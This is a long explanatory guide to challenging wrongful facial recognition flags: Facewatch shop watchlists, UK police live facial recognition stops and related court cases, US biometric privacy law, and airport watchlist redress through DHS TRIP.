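Little is needed to create an entry on Facewatch's list, which is useful to know when disputing one. An authorised member of staff uploads a picture and a written account, and can do this days after the event because Facewatch keeps every visitor's face for up to a week. Nobody needs to have called the police. Southern Co-op, a supermarket chain that used Facewatch, listed people it had identified itself and did not require a conviction (Fortune, 2022). Facewatch's own standard is reasonable suspicion, and it says it won't list people under 18 or over 79 unless they threaten somebody's safety.

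Facewatch reviews each report. According to GB News, its moderators evaluate CCTV footage and witness accounts before they flag anyone. This should catch reports with no evidence, but it is less good at catching a false report that is consistent, since the reviewer sees what the shop chose to send. For example, a B&M shop in Cardiff barred Byron Long, 66, in April 2025 for supposedly stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. He eventually obtained the footage of that visit, which shows him paying for £7 worth of cat treats. Facewatch's head of incident review explained to Long that users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit. The company suspended the user, according to Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*.

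Some false entries may be deliberate. In May 2026, Big Brother Watch reported that a former security guard at a shop with Facewatch cameras had said shops listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". An accusation over a very small sum can also lead to a listing. Home Bargains accused a 64-year-old woman, whom campaigners call Anna, of stealing paracetamol worth 39p. According to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone”* (2025), staff searched her bag and took the tablets she had brought with her, and Facewatch then listed her. She has had counselling since.

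An entry then applies far beyond the shop that made it. SmarterArticles reports that a 2022 complaint to the ICO, which the data rights firm AWO drafted for Big Brother Watch, gave the sharing radius as eight miles in London and 46 in very rural areas. Facewatch may have changed these distances since. A circle with a 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, roughly four-fifths of the area of Wales. Someone listed by mistake in a market town could have trouble buying cheap groceries anywhere within reasonable driving distance.

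The ICO's advice to small retailers allows much more limited sharing. They can warn colleagues, including those in partner stores in the same local area, with a still image and a short description of the risk. In the ICO's example, a shopkeeper bars a violent customer, puts a notice behind the counter and sets a date to review it, perhaps three months later. That example doesn't bind a facial recognition company, but a shopper can fairly ask why someone suspected of a 39p theft should stay on a regional list for up to a year. Under the same guidance, shops with facial recognition should consider case by case whether to add someone to a watchlist.

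Central storage has one advantage for a shopper trying to clear her name. According to Facewatch, other shops see her entry only when she walks in and sets off an alert, so if Facewatch deletes it, the alerts should stop everywhere at once. Nobody could promise the same for a photo shared in a local traders' chat group.

### When the police receive the information too

This advantage shrinks as Facewatch sends more to the police. One of two services it is building is the four-second alert to police, for what its chief executive calls the "worst offenders". Facewatch announced the alert in the summer of 2026 for launch that autumn and planned to test it first with its existing retail partners, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026).

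Facewatch Live collects incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for participating police forces. Live testing began on 23 October 2026. SmarterArticles reports that Facewatch declined to say which forces take part. The company can also share data with Opal, a national police intelligence unit.

Facewatch says retailers asked for a single platform that serves shop staff, security teams and police, and a police force that gets a well-organised file with footage is more likely to act on it. But both services depend on the accuracy of the entries. If an employee lists the wrong man for threatening a cashier with a knife, his entry is the kind Facewatch would send to police, and the officers who respond will reasonably expect him to have a knife.

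Big Brother Watch objects in *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police without telling you* (2026) that people would have no chance to defend themselves. It also cites a recent ICO investigation of the Metropolitan Police's use of a similar system, which found that officers had used the platform without authorisation and unlawfully shared three children's personal information.

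A shopper who finds an entry about herself should ask Facewatch whether it has sent anything to the police and, if so, to which force and when. She can ask the shop the same, because the ICO tells shops to keep a record of what they share with police and why. If either has sent something, she needs to write to the force as well.

### Correcting the entry

A shopper can demand the correction of a watchlist entry but not of a match. According to the ICO, the right to rectification, which lets people have inaccurate data corrected, doesn't apply to a match that a system suggests, because the match is a statistically informed estimate. If the software gave two faces a score of 0.7, the record of that score is accurate even if the faces belong to different people. But an entry that accuses a shopper of stealing on 9 April is a claim of fact about her, and she can show that it is wrong.

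The right can also cover a mislabelled record and any decision or opinion that people based on the match. This matters to someone like Rajah, who had no entry to correct. The shop may well have logged that staff removed a known offender at a particular time, perhaps with a still of his face. Such a log would be a false record about him, and a request that challenged only the software's match would leave it in place.

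A shopper who is wrongly entered on a watchlist should send the company one letter, with evidence attached, asking it to stop using the entry while it checks it, to correct or delete the entry, and to notify everyone who received it. The first request relies on the right to restrict processing, which Facewatch's notice recognises. Without that restriction, the cameras can keep flagging her during the dispute. The ICO says an organisation must inform recipients of a watchlist about corrections unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name the recipients if she asks.

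She can also object to Facewatch using her data. The company's legal basis for using people's data is its "legitimate interest" in preventing crime, and anyone can object to processing on that basis. Facewatch must then show a compelling reason to continue. This helps when the facts are hard to prove either way, because the company has to justify keeping her on the list for a year over a disputed 39p.

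A shopper should get copies of the evidence before asking for deletion, since deletion can remove the evidence along with the accusation. Jennie Sanders got her entry removed, but the footage had already gone. An entry can last a year, and the shop may not keep its CCTV footage that long. If the shop can no longer produce the footage, the shopper should say so in her letter, because data protection law makes the organisation responsible for showing that its records are accurate, and an employee's memory of a busy afternoon is weak evidence.

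### The formal complaint, and the reply to expect

Since 19 June 2026, every organisation that handles personal data in the UK has had to give people a clear way to complain about how it handles their data, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate it and report the outcome, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). The 30-day limit applies only to the acknowledgement. Among businesses that had heard of the Act behind this change, the ICO found that more than two in three didn't know about the new duty or wrongly thought it did not apply to them. Putting "data protection complaint" in the subject line and mentioning the duty can help keep the letter from being treated as a general customer service complaint.

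Both the shop and the vendor of the camera system should get a complaint. In the cases so far, the vendor has tended to hold the shop responsible and the shop has tended to cite human error, while the shop's poster refers customers to the vendor. Persistence has mattered a lot. Danielle Horan, whom two Home Bargains shops turned away, told the BBC that she cleared her name only by emailing repeatedly for days. The ban ended three days after a further investigation began, and both companies apologised.

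Shops usually offer a voucher. B&M offered Long £25, which he refused as an insult. Sainsbury's offered Rajah £75, and Home Bargains offered Horan £100. Arnold got £150 from Sainsbury's and gave it to a food bank, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Clayton's voucher came on condition that he stay silent about the case. Before accepting a voucher, a shopper should ask in writing whether it settles any legal claim or stops her from talking about what happened. She can also ask for things that are easy for the shop to provide and may matter more to her, such as a letter stating that she did nothing wrong.

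She can also ask the shop to change its system or procedures. Sainsbury's says that when a customer complains, it asks Facewatch to suspend the system in that store while the retailer investigates. It did so in East Dulwich after Arnold's case. During a suspension, the store receives no alerts, and the retailer reviews its procedures and retrains staff if necessary. This is the strongest immediate effect any of these shoppers had on the system itself.

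Retailers have a serious case for using the cameras. The British Retail Consortium estimates that shops suffer almost 5.5 million thefts a year and 43,000 incidents of violence against staff, figures that the ICO also quotes. In interim results from a survey by the shop workers' union Usdaw, 71% of staff had been verbally abused, 48% had been threatened by a customer and 9% had been assaulted. Sainsbury's reports that theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its trial shops, and that 92% of identified offenders did not come back. On that basis, it decided to install the system in up to 150 more stores by Christmas 2026, in addition to the 55 that already had it.

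Those results come from the company's own pilot in two shops, Bath and Sydenham. Retailers tend to try new security where crime has been bad lately, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. The offenders who didn't return may be stealing elsewhere, so Sainsbury's gains may not extend to nearby shops. A large effect is still plausible, since a known thief has good reason to leave when staff greet them at the door. A complainant doesn't have to prove that the cameras don't work, because their overall effect doesn't show whether the shop was right about a particular customer.

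The standard answer to individual complaints is that a person made the mistake and the technology worked. Sainsbury's said this about Rajah and Arnold, and Home Bargains and Facewatch said something similar about Horan. It is probably true in all three cases. When Sainsbury's apologised to Rajah, it called his case the first in which a store manager had approached the wrong person. By mid-November it had also wrongly challenged Arnold, Oleh Sinkevych and Monia Indge.

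Human error is a poor defence in law, however, because companies are responsible for what their employees do at work. The vendor's 99.98% figure doesn't cover what happens after an alert reaches the shop. The reply even helps the complainant a little, because it attributes the mistake to human error, which she can have corrected, unlike the software's estimate.

### The Information Commissioner

If the replies are unsatisfactory or don't come, she can complain to the ICO and include copies of the emails. The ICO can investigate, order changes and impose fines, but it can't award her compensation.

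In February 2022 the ICO told Facewatch that its data processing failed to balance the interests of the company and its customers against people's rights. The letter that closed the case in March 2023 lists eight provisions that Facewatch had breached. They cover fairness and transparency, using data only for its stated purpose, not keeping it too long, having a lawful basis, the stricter rules for biometric data and for data about crimes, the protection of children, and a condition in UK law for using sensitive data to prevent unlawful acts. The ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim and that the law allows biometric data to be used for it. Steps taken by Facewatch persuaded the ICO not to take enforcement action, but they are blacked out in the published letter.

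Big Brother Watch treats this outcome as vindication of its July 2022 complaint, although the ICO had sent its findings to Facewatch five months earlier. After the case closed, Facewatch advertised that the "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch". According to Big Brother Watch (2023), the ICO publicly denied having given blanket approval and asked the company to revise its statement and remove the ICO's logo from its promotional material. A shopper can quote this denial if a shop says the regulator has cleared the system.

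Two points from 2023 are worth including in a complaint. First, according to the letter, the ICO will revisit the matter if anyone reports further incidents, and may then consider enforcement. Second, Alex Lawrence-Archer, the solicitor at AWO who represents Anna, says the ICO told Facewatch to use its technology only against serious or repeat offenders. The blacked-out text makes this hard for an outsider to check, but a shopper whom Facewatch listed over a single cheap item can raise this and ask the ICO to confirm what it required.

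Complaining to the ICO can be slow. In February 2026, almost ten months after B&M barred Long, Shipton reported that the ICO had told Long it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. By then the shop had apologised and removed his data, so any result would mainly benefit other people. Spain's regulator has been tougher, and in 2021 it fined a supermarket chain about €2.5 million for using live facial recognition in its stores. Big Brother Watch also suggests writing to one's MP, which won't correct a record but may get a quicker answer from a head office.

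### Going to court

A shopper can sue without the ICO's permission. UK data protection law gives her a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach, including distress. She would have to show a breach, such as an inaccurate entry or unfair use of her data, and show that it caused the harm, for example with a doctor's letter. She generally has six years to sue. In England and Wales, claims of up to £10,000 usually go to the small claims track, where the loser rarely pays the other side's legal fees.

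It is hard to predict how much she would get. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* notes that private companies' use of live facial recognition has not had the legal scrutiny that police use has. The vouchers are some indication of what shops think these incidents are worth, but they don't bind a court.

Other claims depend on what staff did. Calling her a thief in front of other customers may be slander, but she must show serious harm to her reputation, has only a year to sue and faces much higher costs. Locking her in an office may be false imprisonment, but ordering her out of the shop is not, however humiliating it was. Taking her property, as Home Bargains did with Anna's paracetamol, may be a separate wrong.

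### Shoppers in the United States

No general federal law gives American shoppers a right to see what a shop's camera system holds about them. Their options depend on the state and sometimes the city.

Illinois has the strongest statute, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to inform people and get a written release before collecting their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a claimant need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. A shopper scanned there without consent can therefore sue without proving that the flag was wrong. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation.

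Elsewhere, people have narrower rights to sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the biometric statutes in Texas and Washington, and Washington's makes an exception for security purposes. California's privacy law lets consumers ask a large business to disclose, correct or delete their data, subject to exceptions for security, but they can sue under it only over certain data breaches. New York City requires shops that collect biometric data to put up a sign. Customers can sue over a missing sign if the shop doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of a written complaint. Portland, Oregon, bans private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public and lets people sue.

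The older claims of false imprisonment and defamation exist in every state. Most states protect shops through the shopkeeper's privilege, which allows staff to detain a suspected thief if they have reasonable grounds, act reasonably and keep the person no longer than necessary. In a case about an alert, the parties will mostly argue about whether the grounds were reasonable. A guard who compared the faces carefully and saw the person hide something has a good defence, but the defence is weaker if the guard relied on an alert about a theft in another state months earlier, especially if the shop knew that its system often misidentified people. Detailed records like those the Federal Trade Commission gathered about Rite Aid would help a claimant.

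Defamation requires that staff made a false accusation to someone other than the shopper, such as another customer or the police. Many states presume damage when the accusation involves a serious crime. But shops often have a qualified privilege to report suspicions in good faith, and the shopper must then show that staff acted maliciously or, in some states, recklessly.

An American claimant has no general right to see the data held about her, so she may get the alert, the score and the watchlist entry only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Within days, she should send the shop and the vendor a letter telling them to preserve the footage and the alert, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. She should also see a lawyer early, since the deadlines for these claims are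 often only one or two years.

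## Challenging a police stop that followed an alert

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past a Metropolitan Police facial recognition camera near London Bridge, and officers stopped him after the software matched him to a man on the watchlist. Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols London streets to keep young people out of gangs. The man on the watchlist was Thompson's brother, whom a court wanted for breaking bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

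The officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted, according to the High Court judgment in the case he later brought, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). They questioned him anyway, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records on his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* reports that the stop lasted almost 30 minutes and that he showed several identity documents.

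Software can easily confuse brothers, and a human reviewer may do no better. Someone complaining about a stop like this is therefore better off asking what the officers were entitled to do after the alert, and once they began to doubt it.

### What an alert allows an officer to do

In England and Wales, an officer can approach anyone and ask questions, but the person can usually refuse to answer and walk away. Nobody has to carry identity documents, and people must give their name only in certain situations, such as when driving. An officer needs a legal power to hold someone, and the ordinary powers of search and arrest require reasonable suspicion.

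The House of Lords explained that test in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1996). The officer must genuinely suspect the person, and the facts known to that officer must give reasonable grounds for the suspicion. The standard is low, and an officer can meet it and still be wrong. But an officer who looks at the man and concludes that the match is wrong no longer genuinely suspects him. Doubt is less decisive, because an officer can doubt a match and still suspect that it is right.

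An arrest must also be necessary, and the need to find out a person's name can make it so. A person's refusal to identify himself may therefore be a reason to arrest him, but only if the officer already had grounds to suspect him of an offence. Similarly, an officer can take fingerprints in the street without consent only if he reasonably suspects the person of an offence and either cannot readily find out the person's name or has reasonable grounds to doubt the name given. Thompson's refusal did not in itself give the officers grounds to suspect him.

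Under a new policy the Met adopted in September 2024, an alert "on its own" is not enough for an arrest, search or detention. Officers should first make further enquiries, and they must consider whether poor conditions or a system fault could have caused the alert. An alert must not lead automatically to a stop, although the Met expects that officers will usually speak to the person. The policy makes an exception for a "non-compliant subject" when an officer honestly believes he must use his powers before he can check. This exception worries me less than it might, because an internal policy can't lower the legal standard of reasonable suspicion. But someone who calmly exercises the right to walk away may look non-compliant to an officer who has just received an alert.

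The High Court did not decide whether an alert alone could ever amount to reasonable suspicion, but the police have a decent argument that it could. About 2% of the Met's alerts between 1 January and 10 September 2024 were false, and officers act on far less reliable tips. However, that average is a poor guide to whether an alert is correct for a man whose brother is on the list, and an officer can ask him for his name and date of birth in a few seconds. The average matters less as the officer gets more evidence that the match is wrong.

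The reason for the listing matters too. The Met's watchlists can include people subject to court orders, and a correct alert about one of them is not evidence of a new offence. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Officers may have had good reason to check the other 79, but being on the list did not make any of them liable to arrest. If police respond to an alert from a shop's system, their suspicion may rest only on the shop's accusation.

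### During the stop

The most useful question is "Am I free to go, and if not, what power are you using?" The answer commits the officer to a legal basis, and a body-worn camera will usually record it. If the officer claims a power, it is safer to object aloud and comply than to resist, because a person can challenge an unlawful stop later, while resisting may lead to a charge of obstructing or assaulting an officer.

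Showing identification is often the quickest way to end the stop, even though the law rarely requires it. A passport or driving licence works better than a bank card because it has a photograph and a date of birth, which the officer can compare with the police record of the listed person. Mentioning a brother or sister who looks similar can also help. Someone who would rather not give fingerprints can offer a document instead and ask whether the officer is requesting the prints or requiring them. Thompson worried that police would frighten innocent people "into giving over their personal data".

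Afterwards, the person should make the same kind of notes as a wrongly flagged shopper, including the officers' shoulder numbers. Thompson had an unusually good witness in Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who was observing the cameras that day. Most people will have to rely on a passer-by's phone number and the police's own video. Officers should also provide a written record of any search.

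### Complaint and data request

In England and Wales, a complaint goes to the force's professional standards department. People can also submit it through the website of the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the national complaints body, which passes it on to the force. The IOPC investigates the most serious matters, but the force handles most complaints. A complainant who disagrees with the outcome has 28 days to ask for a review. Either the IOPC or the local policing body (in London, the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime) carries out the review, and the force's letter should name the right one. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own complaints bodies.

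Complainants will probably get a more specific reply if, instead of objecting to facial recognition in general, they ask what enquiries the officers made between the alert and the stop, when the officers first doubted the match, why they carried on, and under what power they asked for fingerprints. The force can check each of these against its video. A successful complaint can lead to an explanation, an apology, retraining or disciplinary action, but the reviewers can't award damages.

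The person stopped should send the data request at the same time as the complaint. The Met deletes each watchlist within 24 hours and the footage from its facial recognition cameras within 31 days, subject to some exceptions, so the footage can be deleted before the force answers. The request should ask the force to preserve the footage and the officers' body-worn video, and to disclose the images, score and threshold behind the alert, the watchlist category of the person the applicant was matched to, and any note of why officers accepted the match. The force can withhold information that would harm an investigation or reveal the other person's data, so the applicant may get only their own data from the match.

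Other records help to show whether the police should have used the cameras there. Before each deployment, an officer must complete a form giving its purpose and location, and a senior officer must authorise it. The force also keeps a log during the deployment. The applicant can request these records under freedom of information law.

### Claiming damages

A person whom police held unlawfully can sue for false imprisonment. The claimant has to prove only that officers held them, and the police must then justify the detention. The time limit is generally six years for this claim, one year for a claim under the Human Rights Act and six months for a claim of discrimination by the police.

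Damages for a short unlawful stop are unlikely to be large. In a 1997 case brought by a different Thompson against the Met, the Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour of unlawful detention, which is more than £1,000 in today's money. A court can award more if officers behaved badly or caused psychological harm.

In December 2024, Shaun Thompson agreed with the Met to withdraw the part of his case that concerned the day of the stop, in return for a payment and terms on legal costs. Oswald and colleagues describe the sum as undisclosed. No court has decided whether the officers acted lawfully, so the next person whom police mistake for a relative can't cite a ruling on it.

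### Judicial review and the Bridges case

In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted within its legal powers. The claimant must file promptly, and within three months at the latest. Thompson and Carlo filed their claim on 24 May 2024. Judicial review is not available against a supermarket, but the law firm CMS expects courts to apply much of the same reasoning in privacy claims against companies (*High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*).

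The leading earlier case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Ed Bridges brought it after walking past the force's cameras in Cardiff. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", so published rules must, among other things, let people foresee how officers will use a power. The court found that the force's rules didn't make clear who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check its software for racial or sex bias.

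Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The court considered the effect on him negligible, and did not accept that it carried more weight because many other people had also walked past the cameras. But the police had not stopped Bridges, and he was not on the watchlist, so someone whom officers held and threatened with arrest could argue that this part of the ruling doesn't apply to them.

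### Why Thompson and Carlo lost

The Met decided to review its policy three weeks after it stopped Thompson, and replaced it that September. The claimants then challenged the new version instead. By the January 2026 hearing, the question was whether the new policy left individual officers so much discretion that the use of the cameras depended on their will rather than on rules.

The policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes: policing hotspots, protecting major events or infrastructure, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places in the area. For crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres and scores each one by the number, harm and frequency of crimes there over three years. A hexagon qualifies if it is in the top quarter for its policing area, either for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. The watchlist must fit the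 purpose of the deployment, and a senior officer must find the deployment proportionate.

The claimants argued that these rules still let the police use the cameras in almost any busy place. Their expert, Martin Utley of University College London, estimated that the Met could use them in 85% of its territory, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met replied that hotspots cover 25% of London and that it could physically deploy cameras in only 7.6%.

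On 21 April 2026, the court dismissed the claim. It refused to admit Utley's reports because the share of London covered doesn't show whether a policy is lawful. The breadth of a power doesn't determine whether it has clear limits or is arbitrary. The claimants had also accepted that the police have the power to use the technology and, unlike Bridges, had not identified any specific missing safeguard.

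I find this convincing on the question the judges were asked, with one reservation. The Met can designate a hotspot from crime data, intelligence "and/or operational experience". The judges said that this experience must still indicate a crime rate in the top quarter, and that it means the force's knowledge, not an officer's hunch. That is a real constraint on paper, but an outsider would find it hard to check whether the police had kept to it.

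### What the court did not decide

In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) calls the claimants' case surprisingly narrow. The judges left several larger questions open, mostly because nobody had argued them properly.

| Question | Why the judges left it open | What could help a later claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Met's use of the cameras necessary and proportionate? | The claimants did not raise it | The facts of a particular deployment or stop |
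| Does the policy lead to racial discrimination? | Counsel "no more than faintly asserted" it | Locations, stops and false alerts by ethnic group |
| Did the Met meet its equality duty? | The claimants did not raise it | The Met's impact assessments and software tests |
| Does the Met reuse watchlists in different places? | The claim did not cover it | Deployment forms and watchlist sizes |
| Does the policy work for permanent cameras? | The judges considered it speculation | The rules for the cameras that the Met now plans |

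Discrimination may be the most promising argument. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test this one passed, so a claimant with good data might succeed where Thompson and Carlo did not. They also agreed that it was hard to explain as coincidence why two watchlists were exactly the same size, but said this concerned how the Met applied its policy, not whether the policy was lawful.

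A claimant challenging permanent facial recognition cameras could now point to a real system. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met plans to put cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed such cameras and police made 173 arrests.

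### Testing what officers actually do

A challenge to a policy does not test how officers apply it. Carlo gave evidence that signs near the cameras were inadequate, and that an officer had treated a covered face as suspicious while admitting that covering it was legal. The judges excluded this evidence because it concerned practice rather than the policy. Both points could matter a great deal in a claim by someone whom police had stopped for covering her face.

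The Met's victory may help such a claimant. The court upheld the policy because it contains real constraints, and a public body must normally follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. If officers detain someone on an alert alone, that person's lawyer can argue that the Met broke its own rule.

Courts in Buenos Aires looked more directly at how the city used live facial recognition, which it introduced in 2019 to find fugitives. That year, police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because a wanted list contained his identity number instead of the number of another man with a similar name. In 2022, a judge suspended the system after finding that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people, although the list of fugitives had only about 40,000 names. The city's policy did not disclose those requests. Later that year, another judge ruled that the city had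 introduced the system unconstitutionally, without oversight that the law required.

### The appeal

According to Page, Thompson has said he intends to appeal. Nine days after the ruling, Big Brother Watch was asking for donations towards the appeal in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). An appeal needs a court's permission. By early December 2026 there had been no public report of a permission decision or a hearing, so the High Court's ruling stands. An appeal court would probably consider the same narrow question, so even a win for Thompson might not settle the questions in the table.

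### The government's plans

On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Police use currently depends on common law powers, data protection and human rights law, and local policies, whereas the EU already has specific limits on live use by police. The new law would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and forces would have to use technology that had passed independent tests for bias. Police and businesses, including shops, would have separate statutory codes.

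Under the plan, police could use the cameras only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This resembles the requirement of reasonable suspicion that wanted people may be there, which Bridges had asked for and the courts had considered unnecessary. But with watchlists as long as the Met's, an officer could honestly believe that somebody on the list might be in almost any busy street. The rule would restrict police more if they had to explain why they expected particular people, or a particular group, to be there.

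A new independent watchdog would monitor police forces and, in extreme cases, could ask a court for an injunction to stop one from using the technology. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. This would fill a gap, since Thompson and Carlo had to raise money and go to court for a ruling on the Met's policy. Oswald and colleagues had called for a regulator that could intervene in practice as well as review policies.

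The announcement doesn't mention complaints from individuals. Even with a single watchdog, a person wrongly stopped would still have to go to different bodies for different parts of the problem. The force and the IOPC look at how officers behaved, the Information Commissioner looks at the data, and only a court can award damages if the force won't settle. Each may reasonably say that another is responsible for part of the problem.

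Giving the watchdog sole charge of these complaints would solve some of this, because one investigator could compare the alert with the officers' video, but it would duplicate the IOPC's work on misconduct. More modestly, the watchdog could receive every complaint that involves an alert, order the force to keep the records, and pass any allegation against officers to the IOPC. It would then learn about errors that forces had not counted, which it would need to know before asking for an injunction.

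William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises on and reviews the use of these technologies, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he listed several things that the government had not explained:

- which safeguards will be in the law itself and which in the code
- how the law will define necessity and proportionality
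- who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable
- what meaningful oversight will involve, and how national standards will develop
- how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses
- whether the watchdog will have enough money and staff

The first of these matters most to someone challenging a stop. If the rule against detaining people on an alert alone is in the law, a court can enforce it directly. If it is in a code, its effect depends on what the law says about breaching the code. At present it is a policy that each police force can rewrite. Webster has also seen forces use the technology differently, so a person's protection may depend on where police stop them.

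The government plans to include these measures in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. The bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

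## Challenging a flag at an airport

A wrong flag at an airport may delay a traveller by two minutes at a passport desk or stop her flying for years. When a camera fails to match her face with her passport, an officer nearby can resolve the problem. A match to a security watchlist depends on records that airport staff don't control and the government will rarely discuss. When a body scanner marks a place on the body, a search there clears the flag but doesn't fix whatever caused it.

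### Face checks against a passport

At many American airport security lanes run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a traveller puts her passport or driving licence into a reader and looks at a camera, and software compares her face with the photo on the document. Passport gates in Britain and the EU make the same one-to-one comparison with the photo on the passport's chip. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) instead compares each face with a small gallery of photos that the government already holds of the people expected on the flight.

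The usual error is to reject a genuine traveller. The officer who then checks her document can also ask questions or take fingerprints. Passport officers did no better than students in the Australian matching test, so showing a second photo ID is more useful than asking the officer to look again.

In NIST's continuing tests, the best one-to-one algorithms reject well under 1% of genuine travellers when set to accept about one impostor in a million. Error rates are higher at airports, where the camera may capture a face at an angle and a licence photograph may be ten years old. In 2024 a group of US senators estimated that a 3% error rate would mean about 68,000 mismatches a day if TSA used the software on every passenger. Frontex, the EU's border agency, advised in 2015 that gates should reject no more than 5% of genuine travellers. NIST's 2019 study found that false rejections in border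 photographs were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, so these travellers will have to see an officer more often.

Whether travellers can decline a face scan depends on where they are and what passport they hold. At a US security lane, anyone can ask the officer to check the document by eye instead. US citizens can ask for the same at the border, but since December 2025 a federal rule has let Customs and Border Protection photograph nearly all foreigners on arrival and departure. In Britain, travellers can join the queue for a staffed desk. The EU can refuse entry to visitors who won't give the biometric data its border system requires.

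Air travellers in the United States can easily miss their right to opt out of facial recognition. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), published by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, draws on reports from domestic travellers at 91 airports. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99% of the 420 reports mentioned no spoken notice of this right, and half mentioned no sign. Of those who did opt out, 67% described verbal abuse, public shaming or what felt like extra scrutiny. People who fill in a campaign group's scorecard are probably more alert to bad treatment than most passengers, so the 67% may be too high for travellers in general. This bias is less likely to explain the lack of notice, since these people were the most likely to look for it.

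The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, published a staff report on TSA's face checks in 2025. Its staff recommended that the checks stay voluntary and that TSA explain the choice to passengers more clearly. The board had lost most of its members that January and had no quorum. Its recommendations don't bind TSA even when it has one. If an officer pressures a passenger into a scan, she can cite the report in a complaint, but the report doesn't itself give her a legal claim.

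### The American watchlist and its redress form

The FBI-run Threat Screening Center maintains the US terrorist watchlist, which covers people the government knows or reasonably suspects to be involved in terrorism, and some of their associates. People on its No Fly List can't board a flight to, from or over the United States, while those on its Selectee List get extra searches. Most matches start from the name and date of birth that airlines send to TSA before a flight, although the watchlist also holds photographs and fingerprints. A traveler can therefore be flagged because she shares a name with a suspect, before any camera has recorded her.

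Travelers can challenge a flag through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). TSA's *DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* advises people to apply if they can't print a boarding pass, if officials delay or refuse them at the gate or border, or if they repeatedly get additional screening.

Travellers apply through an online form, giving their details and an account of what happened. US citizens send a copy of an unexpired passport, or of another photo ID if they have none. In a 2025 filing, DHS estimated that the form takes 30 minutes, half its earlier estimate, after testing it on five people. Listing each incident with its date, airport and flight number helps, because a pattern is harder to attribute to random selection.

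The applicant then gets an e-mail with a redress control number, which she can use to follow the case online. DHS's *Step 3*, an archived guide, explains that the status "Pending Paperwork" means the office needs something more from her. If her details match or nearly match a watchlist record, the case goes to the Threat Screening Center. Staff there consult the agency that nominated the listed person and decide whether the applicant is that person and, if so, whether she still belongs on the list. Other cases stay with TSA, CBP or whichever agency caused the problem.

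At the end of the process, the traveller gets a letter that may say the government has made any necessary changes to her records, but neither confirms nor denies that she was on the watchlist. The government argues that an answer could lead a suspect to change his behaviour or destroy evidence, or could expose an informant. That is a fair reason for withholding evidence, but it is less convincing when the traveller has already been refused a seat on an aircraft and can guess that she is listed.

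For a traveller who shares a suspect's name, the redress number is more useful than the letter. TSA puts people it has misidentified on a Cleared List, and they should stop having trouble if they enter the number whenever they book. CBP can create an override record so that its officers don't pull the traveller aside again. Everyone who applies gets a number, so having one doesn't show that the government has cleared them.

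### How often it works

DHS expects about 26,000 redress applications a year, and TSA assigns ten full-time staff to them, which works out to about ten applications per person per working day. Most are not about the watchlist. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted roughly 20,000 applications from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289, about 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it.

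| Outcome of the 289 watchlist cases | People |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Never on it, mistaken for someone who was | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 |

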